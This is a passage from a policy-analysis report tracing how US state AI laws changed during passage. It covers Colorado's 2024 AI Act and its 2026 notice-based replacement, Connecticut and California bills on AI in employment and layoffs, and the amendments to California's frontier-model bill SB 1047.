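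A year later, Senate Bill 22-113 on facial recognition won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill, though it was no milder. According to Jacobson and colleagues, it paused new purchases of the technology by police and public schools, imposed interim rules and set up a working group to develop permanent ones. Racial discrimination was only one of several harms that legislators discussed.

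The witnesses were also very different. All six academics who gave evidence favored restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little lobbying experience. The technology's users were divided. The association of police chiefs supported a pause until there were rules, while David Shipley of the Colorado Information Sharing Consortium argued that facial recognition could improve public safety if used under reasonable policies.

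The less prominent bias frame may have helped win Republican votes, but so may the academics, the weaker industry opposition, or the choice to restrict government agencies instead of private companies. Two laws are too few to separate these explanations. I would give the insurers' opposition at least as much weight as the frame, because insurers were organized, well established and directly affected. Democrats also controlled the legislature, so they did not need Republican votes to pass the insurance law.

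### Choosing an easier policy area

Jacobson and colleagues partly attribute these differences to what they call subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem is the group of officials, lobbyists and experts who regularly work on an area such as insurance or policing, along with their usual arguments and preferred solutions. AI affects many areas and did not yet have its own subsystem, so sponsors could try to place a bill in whichever one was politically easiest. Subsystem shopping differs from venue shopping, in which advocates look for a friendlier institution such as a court, because a sponsor can stay in the same legislature and change what kind of issue the bill is about.

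In Idaho, an ACLU witness described a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in Medicaid decisions. The example interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, and it helped shift the debate from criminal justice to how government uses software. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as policing. Including schools probably helped the bill, since only 18 percent of Republicans in the researchers' survey, compared with 51 percent of Democrats, thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits.

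Subsystem shopping is an easy explanation to apply after the fact, because any bill that passes comfortably can seem to have been in the right policy area. Illinois's 2021 bill offers a small check. The same text passed a House cybersecurity committee unanimously but divided the Senate Judiciary committee 6–3, as subsystem shopping would predict. But the committees had different members, and the full House also passed the bill easily, so the policy area may not explain the difference.

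The choice of cases matters too. Jacobson and colleagues selected theirs from 19 AI laws enacted between 2019 and 2022, most of which only encouraged AI, studied it or built up the government's expertise. Idaho's bill only narrowly got through its first committee with the bias test still in it. If a few members had voted differently, the study would not have included its clearest example of a frame and a provision changing together. The cases also end in 2022, two years before Colorado passed a much broader law on discrimination by AI.

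## Colorado's AI Act, 2024 to 2026: from preventing discrimination to giving notice

Colorado's next AI law applied the bias frame to far more of the economy than its earlier laws on insurers and facial recognition. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024, making Colorado the first state with a comprehensive AI statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law requires companies to tell people about automated decisions but drops the 2024 act's requirement to check those decisions for discrimination.

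### The 2024 act

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide who gets a job, a home, health care, an education or another necessity. Developers and the organizations that use these systems, known as deployers, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment on grounds such as race or sex.

Deployers also had to run a risk management program and assess their systems' impact every year, and companies had to report discrimination to the state's attorney general. A bank that used AI to screen loan applicants, for example, would have had to check each year whether the system treated some groups worse, deal with any problems, and tell the attorney general if the system had discriminated. The yearly assessment was an evaluation mandate, and the reports were a form of incident reporting.

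Polis signed the act despite having "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. He objected to the act's "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to reduce the burden. His argument was closest to the competitiveness frame, although it concerned the cost of doing business in Colorado more than competition with rivals. The bill's text and its signing statement therefore had different frames from the start.

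The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session, and Polis called a special session later that year, partly to try again. They still could not agree on new duties, but they postponed the whole act to 30 June 2026 without deleting any provisions.

Meanwhile, a working group that Polis set up after signing the act was looking for a replacement. Its draft moved from governance requirements to consumer notices, plain-language explanations, human review and record-keeping, according to Boudjalis in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*.

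### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect, xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that the company's constitutional claims concerned free speech, equal protection, due process and the limits on states' power over interstate commerce. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that the act was "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law" but an attempt to build the state's preferred views into AI systems.

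The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* quotes one official, Harmeet Dhillon, accusing Colorado of forcing companies to advance a "radical, far left worldview". Another official, Brett Shumate, claimed that the act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias". The department used "bias" to mean a political slant in AI products, while Colorado's legislators had used it to mean unequal treatment of people.

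Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On 27 April, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued. Violations before then will also carry no penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order as also covering any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session.

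### What legislators deleted and what they kept

Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the judge's order. The Senate passed the bill 34–1 on 7 May and the House passed it 57–6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction.

The table compares the two laws, using EPIC's list of deletions, Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison, and the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

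| Provision in the 2024 act | What the 2026 act requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Nothing | Deleted |
| Risk management program | Nothing | Deleted |
| Annual impact assessment | Nothing | Deleted |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Nothing | Deleted |
| Developers' documentation for deployers | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions | Weakened |
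| Record-keeping | Records for at least three years | Kept |
| Notice that a company uses AI | Notice before use, for which a prominent public posting is enough | Kept |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | A plain-language account within 30 days, including the technology's role | Kept, with a deadline |
| Correction of personal data | Correction of factual errors, but not of scores or predictions | Kept |
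| Human review | A trained reviewer who can override the decision, where "commercially reasonable" | Kept, with a detailed standard for reviewers |

The start date for the surviving duties moved again, to 1 January 2027.

The four deleted duties were already missing when senators introduced SB 26-189. The introduced text has the same definitions, documentation duties and main notice requirements as the final act, despite six amendments. As with Illinois's 2021 bill, comparing only the introduced and final versions would not reveal the deletions, because most of the bargaining over the main duties took place before the bill existed.

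The new act works through individual complaints. An employer that uses software to score job applicants must first post a notice. If the score contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role and the applicant's rights. The applicant can then correct errors, such as a wrong employment date, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person must look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the score.

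These steps can catch a mistake about one person but are poorly suited to finding a pattern across applicants. Suppose the software rejects 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men with similar qualifications. All 100 rejected applicants could receive accurate explanations and find no errors in their data without learning about the 20-point gap. The annual impact assessment would have required the employer to look for it.

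Discrimination is still illegal. The 2026 act confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under existing anti-discrimination law, divides liability according to fault, and voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. But a rejected applicant suing under that law would have to find a pattern of discrimination without the help of an assessment.

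Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or cannot be fixed. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require less than half of one full-time employee.

### Who supported the replacement

The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association both supported the bill when a Senate committee heard it on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists 12 witnesses in favor, 10 who wanted amendments, one neutral and none opposed.

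The witnesses who wanted amendments included the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, but also Consumer Reports, two labor groups and the Women's Foundation of Colorado, so the witnesses did not divide into business and civil rights groups. Disability advocates, the teachers' union, hospitals and school executives supported the bill. The act exempts hospitals from most of its duties and lets schools use their existing procedures for student records, which may help explain why hospitals and school executives supported it.

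The sponsors, Robert Rodriguez and James Coleman, introduced the bill as a measure on automated decision-making technology that would replace the 2024 standards. The enacted text never uses the phrase "algorithmic discrimination". In the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the attorney general's staff call the earlier law the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act". That name slightly exaggerates the change, because the 2024 bill was officially titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence" (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). Still, the law's central duty had changed from preventing discrimination to informing people.

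EPIC criticized the replacement for removing "important safety and testing requirements", exempting many industries and giving individuals no right to sue under it. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado supported the bill, according to the hearing summary, which doesn't give a reason. The two groups may have been comparing it with different alternatives. EPIC compared it with the 2024 act as written. For a Colorado group in May 2026, the realistic alternative was an act that the attorney general could not enforce, the governor wanted to change and a court might strike down. Compared with that, a right to human review and a clear statement that discrimination law applies to AI could look like a gain.

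### Why the anti-discrimination duties disappeared

Party control does not explain the change well, since Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in both 2024 and 2026. The effort to weaken the act began before the lawsuit. Polis had asked for changes nearly two years earlier, and legislators had already tried twice to make them.

Polis's argument about compliance costs applied equally in 2025, when the amendments failed, so it doesn't explain the timing. By May 2026, the working group had produced a draft, xAI and the Justice Department were in court, and the start date was weeks away. The lawsuit probably made the act's defenders more willing to compromise, since they might have lost the anti-discrimination duties in court anyway. EPIC observed that SB 26-189 removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged and might make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

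The provisions legislators kept fit the cost explanation somewhat better than the lawsuit explanation. xAI objected to compelled speech, but legislators kept the mandatory notices, which are also compelled speech. They entirely dropped the annual assessments and risk programs, the kind of continuing work that made the act expensive to follow. This is only modest evidence, because courts tend to accept required factual disclosures more readily than rules about what a product may say, so a legislature worried only about losing in court could have made the same choice.

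The federal government's wider campaign against state AI laws added to the pressure, but Polis needed little persuading. He had publicly supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed. Federal pressure continued even after Colorado legislators repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a new federal proposal in July 2026 specifically mentioned the repealed ban.

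The change of frame is hardest to assess because it appeared in the same draft as the deletions. The working group may have dropped the duties because it now saw AI as a problem of transparency, or it may have adopted the language of transparency because only the notice duties were left. The second explanation seems more likely because the governor and industry had long objected to the costs. The new frame may still have helped the bill pass by such large margins, since a technology company and a civil rights group can both favor telling people how a company made a decision. Idaho's 2019 bill changed in a similar way, losing its bias test while its public-access duty grew stronger.

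Colorado's insurance law shows that an evaluation mandate framed around bias can survive. The industry opposed the law in 2021, but it still requires insurers to test their systems for discrimination. SB 26-189 left that duty in place and treats insurers subject to the 2021 law as complying with the new act in their insurance business. The insurance mandate's narrower scope and existing regulator may have protected it more than any framing of the problem could.

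### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The new act depends heavily on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. Its duties apply only when a system "materially influences" a decision, so the meaning of that phrase determines how many decisions are covered, as "solely" did in Illinois's 2021 law. "Materially influences" is broader than "solely" and broader than the standard in California's new privacy rules, which cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

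The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October. In the revised draft, the office presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the system's output about the person and that output was consistent with the outcome. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

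Business groups think this covers too much. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the test confuses correlation with causation. The objection has some force. If software recommends rejecting 70 percent of applicants and a recruiter reads its recommendations but gives them no weight, about 70 percent of the recruiter's rejections will match the software's advice by chance. But the employer, unlike the applicant, knows how it reached its decision, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence.

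The Chamber also wanted at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw complained that the office had published no quantitative analysis of the rules' cost to businesses. Arguments about cost had by then shaped the debate for more than two years, so an analysis would have been useful much earlier.

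At a public hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. But Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The rules could also strengthen the act. For example, the August draft would require companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, while the act requires only a description of the decision and the technology's role in it.

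The lawsuit could delay enforcement of all these duties. The April order gave xAI 28 days after Colorado adopted new legislation or rules to request an injunction or amend its complaint (HR Dive, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. If the suspension lasts into 2027, companies will be legally required to send notices from 1 January, but the attorney general cannot penalize those that do not until two weeks after the court rules.

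## Laws about jobs: layoff disclosure and limits on automated management

Thirteen days after Colorado replaced its AI Act, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a law that requires large employers to say whether a layoff was related to AI. Legislators whose main concern is work have mostly written provisions that collect information about employers, as this one does, or that give workers rights against automated decisions. They have seldom required anyone to test the AI.

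### Connecticut's question about layoffs

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of certain plant closings and mass layoffs. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 has required employers filing these notices with the state's Labor Department to say whether the job cuts have any connection to their use of AI "or another technological change", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A company could answer yes because it replaced its clerks with a language model or because it installed self-checkout machines, so the state may struggle to count AI layoffs separately.

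The act also regulates software used in hiring and other employment decisions. Employers must start giving notices about it on 1 October 2027, according to Proskauer. But Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, note that the employment provisions require no risk assessments or internal governance, and that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination", the central term of Colorado's 2024 act. The absence of these duties doesn't show that Connecticut's legislators removed them, since they may never have been in an earlier draft. The employment provisions resemble Colorado's 2026 law, which also relies on notices.

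The law addresses bias through liability and does not require employers to test their automated tools. An employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that it used an automated tool, as the National Law Review explains, but a court may consider whether it tested the tool for bias, along with the quality, date and results of the testing. This gives employers a reason to test, though an employer that found a large gap between groups and did nothing would presumably be helped little by the testing.

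### California's SB 7 and its successor

California's legislators worried more about software that manages workers than about software that replaces them. In December 2024, Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7 to regulate automated decision systems at work, meaning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgment.

Before the bill reached the governor, Assembly amendments removed the companies that sell these systems from its scope, so every provision applied only to employers, according to the California Legislature's *SB 7*. CSDA (2025), an association of local public agencies, told its members that legislators also removed workers' rights to appeal decisions and to sue.

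Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway on 13 October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces his reasons. He agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers, but said the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought its restrictions were too broad, citing its ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input. He said using those ratings could be a valuable way to reward good employees. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for listening to the bill's opponents.

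McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions. Newsom signed it on 30 September. The table compares the vetoed text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), the March version described in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| Provision | SB 7, vetoed 2025 | SB 947, March 2026 | SB 947, signed 2026 |
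|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | To workers and job applicants | None | None |
| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Predicting workers' behavior | Banned for the exercise of legal rights | Banned generally | Banned only if the employer also acts against a worker for exercising legal rights |
| Using personal data to set pay | No specific limit | Limited | No specific limit |
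| Human check before discipline or firing | Review of the output and any other relevant information | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which can rely on the system's own data |
| Use of output that fails the check | No specific rule | Banned | Banned |
| Access to data behind a decision | Copy of 12 months' data | Copy, plus any completed impact assessments | Description of the data |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
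| Lawsuits by workers | No | Yes | No |

The final law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It meets both of Newsom's objections, since McNerney left out the notices before use from the start and legislators removed the customer ratings ban in June. In his 2025 veto message, Newsom wrote about burdens on businesses and useful tools that employers might lose. In his announcement of the new law, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), he said AI should not "come at the expense of workers and families" and presented the law as ensuring that real people review automated decisions. Announcements of new laws tend to sound more enthusiastic than veto messages, so this change in emphasis is weak evidence that he saw the problem differently by then.

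The jobs frame dominated in both years. McNerney said SB 947 was meant to keep "robo bosses" from running California businesses. Because the frame was the same but one bill failed and the other passed, the frame cannot explain the different outcomes. The changes to the text are a simpler explanation.

Legislators also made cuts that Newsom's message had not specifically requested. They removed the right to sue between committee hearings on 10 and 23 June. Later amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the term for cutting someone off from a gig-work app, according to the successive versions summarized in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Drivers who work as independent contractors therefore lost protection. Uber and Lyft were among about 50 organizations that had registered their opposition by June, so lobbying is a plausible explanation, but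 the amendments do not show who requested them.

In June, the bill still banned systems that "predict or take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights. The final law changed "or" to "and", so an employer could use software to predict which employees might join a union without breaking this rule, as long as it did not act against them.

The human check is weaker for a similar reason. The Senate committee described a Mr. Diallo, a contractor in Los Angeles whose employer's computer systems locked him out because a departing manager had not renewed his contract in new software. His bosses took three weeks to find out why. If a law like SB 947 had covered him and his employer's systems, a reviewer who used only the data behind the decision would have seen an expired contract and could have upheld the lockout. An independent investigation would have been more likely to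 include a call to his current manager.

The final law is stronger than SB 7 in two respects. Employers cannot use a system's output to discipline or fire someone unless they corroborate it. In some enforcement cases, once use of a system is proven, the employer must show that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. But the final law says the Labor Commissioner "may" enforce it, where earlier versions said "shall". Cost may be the reason, since the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) cites an estimate that administration would probably cost millions of dollars a year.

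### From job protection to job statistics

Newsom signed a second bill the same day, SB 951, which began as a way to slow layoffs. The March 2026 version would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before AI or other technology displaced a specified number of workers, and prohibited them from discharging those workers during the notice period, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026).

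The early bill contained much more, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The notice applied to layoffs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Employers with more than 100 workers had to give displaced staff the first chance at other jobs in the company, and those that gave no notice owed back pay. Employers also had to tell the state if they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

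Legislators first cut the notice period to 60 days. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that by 22 June, the bill covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers "caused in whole" by AI or other automation. An employer could have avoided giving notice by pointing to any other cause, much as Illinois employers could avoid reporting race data by involving a recruiter in the decision.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) adds details to California's existing 60-day notices for mass layoffs, closures and relocations at sites with at least 75 workers, rather than creating a separate notice. If automation caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must give the number, occupations and locations of the affected workers, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system. The state must publish summaries every quarter. The test for whether automation caused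 the losses is broader than in the June version, so it should cover more layoffs, but employers can carry out layoffs as before.

The notice about hiring became a state report due by January 2028. That change could hide a large part of AI's effect. Consider a department of 200 people in which 15 percent leave each year and the company replaces nobody:

200 × 0.85³ ≈ 123

After three years, 77 jobs have gone without a single layoff, so the employer has nothing to report.

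By July, legislators were describing SB 951 as a way to fill a gap in knowledge. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) opens by saying that policymakers "lack reliable data" on how automation contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. Reporting directly addresses that gap but does little for people losing their jobs. The early bill already included public reporting as well as job protection, so the data argument did not create the reporting duty. The argument may have helped that duty survive, or it may only have been a convenient way to describe what remained of the bill.

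### Federal reporting bills

The best-known proposal in Congress on AI and jobs was designed from the beginning to collect data. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act on 5 November 2025. Under the bill, large employers and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI. The department would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025).

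"Good policy starts with good data," Warner said in announcing the bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*, 2025). Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) contrasted the senators' concern about jobs with the Trump administration's promotion of AI as a key to American competitiveness. A reporting duty is probably one of the easier provisions to reconcile with competitiveness, because it does not restrict what companies build or how they use it.

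The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It does not appear to have become law by August 2026. A selective tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026), which covers employment, listed only one enacted law on 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

Five other bills introduced in the year to 15 March 2026 explicitly addressed AI's effects on the labor market. In *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, the research organization GovAI finds that the six bills mainly prioritized better data and support for training. GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A call center might dismiss 100 people in the month that it installs a chatbot and loses its largest client. Managers may not know how many of those layoffs the chatbot caused, and they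 have reasons to overstate the number to impress investors or understate it to avoid criticism.

### Why these bills rarely require tests

Legislators who want to know about layoffs have to ask employers, however they frame AI, because tests of a model don't measure layoffs. Two insurers could buy the same claims-processing model, with the same test results, and one might dismiss 60 clerks while the other kept its staff and took on more customers. A compute threshold would be no more useful, since a small, cheap model may be good enough to replace a clerk.

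Management software is different because testing could reveal some of its harms. The Assembly privacy committee described cameras in delivery vans that penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and video interview tools that gave people higher scores for wearing glasses or sitting in front of more books. Mandatory evaluations might have revealed both faults. Colorado's 2024 act, which was framed around bias, required yearly assessments of hiring software. The closest provision in SB 947 was a right to see any impact assessment that an employer had already completed, and legislators deleted it.

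The way legislators framed the problem may have influenced their choice of remedy. If the complaint is that a machine should not decide whether to fire someone, making the machine more accurate doesn't resolve it, but adding a human reviewer does. The Senate privacy committee called bias and discrimination "perhaps the most significant problem" with automated decisions, yet the bill's main remedy was human review. Unions also have their own reasons to prefer rights that workers can use over technical assessments that employers or consultants would carry out.

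California's politics alone cannot explain the lack of testing, because the same legislature and governor were willing to regulate AI products directly when the subject was children or patients. In the same month, Newsom signed a bill requiring independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). He also announced a requirement for developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps to reduce bias. Those bills affected particular industries, whereas SB 947 affected nearly every employer in the state, including local governments, so it faced different opposition.

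A clear counterexample would be a bill that its sponsors defended mainly as protecting workers and that required a developer to test its model. None of SB 7, SB 947 and SB 951 requires this, and testing is not among the main priorities that GovAI found in the six federal bills. Connecticut's SB 5 also protects whistleblowers and requires internal reporting at certain developers of advanced AI, but Shipman & Goodwin describe it as a wide-ranging "online safety" and AI bill, and the concern about layoffs does not explain its duties for developers. Illinois's 2021 law is closer to a counterexample, since it makes some employers report data that could reveal bias in hiring software, but its sponsor presented it as a measure about race.

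## California SB 1047: a bill about catastrophe, amended and vetoed in 2024

Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, on 7 February 2024. It required a developer to test its model, which none of California's bills about jobs did. Both chambers passed it that August after weakening or removing several of its provisions, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

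### The bill as introduced

In the findings of its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Legislature first cites the state's lead in AI, then warns that future systems could help create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform about as well.

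Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made this determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the other duties.

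Any other developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. It could not begin training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, which would also issue standards and accredit auditors. The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

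### What changed before the veto

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Most of the important changes came afterward, in Wiener's amendments of 5 June, the Assembly privacy committee's proposed amendments of 18 June, and another set in mid-August. The table ends with the version both chambers passed, the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

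| Provision | February | After the June amendments | Enrolled in August | Outcome before the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute; FLOP figure adjustable from 2027 | Same | Weakened |
| Threshold for treating a fine-tuned model as new | None | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Added, then raised |
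| Safety determination before training | Required | None | None | Deleted |
| Safety and security protocol | Required | Required | Required and published with redactions, but with a lower standard of care | Weakened, with publication added |
| Shutdown capability | Model and copies in a person's control | Only what the developer controls | Same | Weakened |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury penalty | Weakened |
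| Frontier Model Division | Created | Created, under a five-member board | Replaced by an existing agency and a nine-member board | Deleted |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, if the incident raises the risk of critical harm | Same, to the attorney general | Weakened, deadline kept |
| Third-party audit | "As appropriate" | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026, no certificate needed | Added, then made earlier but less strict |
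| Penalties without harm or imminent risk | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly removed | Weakened |
| Uniform public prices for AI and computing | Required | Required | None | Deleted |
| Identity checks on large computing customers | Required | Required | Required | Kept |

The bill's findings about weapons and human control are identical in the February and August versions. Most of its provisions changed while the framing in its text did not, so a change in that framing cannot explain which provisions survived, and the arguments people made for each amendment explain more.

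### Start-ups and open models

According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations, and that the words "similar or greater performance" would eventually cover small developers. On 5 June, Wiener deleted those words and added the $100 million cost test to protect start-ups. He argued that the bill would now leave "startups free to innovate without any new burdens".

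A model had to pass both tests to be covered, so the real threshold depended on the price of computing:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and ($100 million ÷ price per FLOP)

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the law would now weaken over time. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations might cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would not be covered. If prices halved, the threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. The February version would have covered more models as better training methods let them reach the same performance with less compute. Mowshowitz still hoped the change would matter little, since the biggest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million.

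Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download and alter a copy, and the developer cannot shut that copy down. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the shutdown duty and liability for other people's uses would discourage companies from releasing open models. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to models and copies under the developer's control. Mowshowitz thought the bill had always meant this, but he also pointed out that the exemption undermines the duty's purpose, since a dangerous model is no safer when its developer has lost control of it.

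The February bill also set no threshold for when someone who retrained a model became responsible for it. Wiener first set the threshold at 25 percent of the original training compute, and the privacy committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that amount, the original developer would still have to guard against the altered model causing a catastrophe.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) doubted that a developer could do so. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while the company said that fine-tuning could begin to change its models' behavior with roughly 200,000, or about one for every 65 million in the original training. The committee postponed the problem by letting the Frontier Model Division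 revise the figure from 2027.

In August, Wiener added a permanent $10 million cost minimum for fine-tuning. This would have changed nothing at first, because fine-tuning at the existing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $21 million, at a rate of $70 million per 10^26 operations. The minimum mainly reassured people who modify open models that no agency could later impose duties on smaller projects. It did little for the companies that release those models, since they remained responsible for versions fine-tuned below the threshold.

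### The regulator, liability and audits

One industry complaint led lawmakers to make the bill stricter. In April, the California Legislature changed the mandatory safety determination into an optional "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because developers had to judge a model's capabilities before they had trained it. The complaint was overstated, since a developer without the exemption could still train the model if it followed the bill's other rules. The privacy committee agreed that judging an untrained model was confusing, but it responded by abolishing the exemption, so every covered developer had to meet the full set of duties.

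The same committee made audits compulsory. Its analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies mention human extinction and say the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". This is the best evidence in the bill's history that talk of catastrophe helped produce a provision. But the argument about incentives would justify audits under any frame, including bias, and the February bill already included a voluntary system for accrediting auditors.

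The August amendments mostly concerned enforcement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for many of them. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) accepted that future AI could cause catastrophes and that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent them. It opposed letting the state enforce detailed standards before any harm had occurred, because AI safety was so new that officials might require the wrong precautions. It preferred that companies write their own protocols and face liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe. Liability, however, compensates people only after a disaster, and a company may be unable to pay for one that kills thousands.

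Wiener accepted much of this. He cut the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty and the uniform pricing rule from the bill, along with most penalties for violations that caused no harm or imminent risk. He also changed the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance", which concerns whether the model is safe, to "reasonable care", which concerns how the developer behaved. A developer that tested carefully but missed a dangerous capability would have had a better defense under the new standard.

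Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He said the division was removed because of worries about "excessive institutional overhead", and the standard was changed because developers cannot foresee every harm. Some of the division's powers moved to the Government Operations Agency, including the power to update the compute threshold, issue guidance and regulate auditors.

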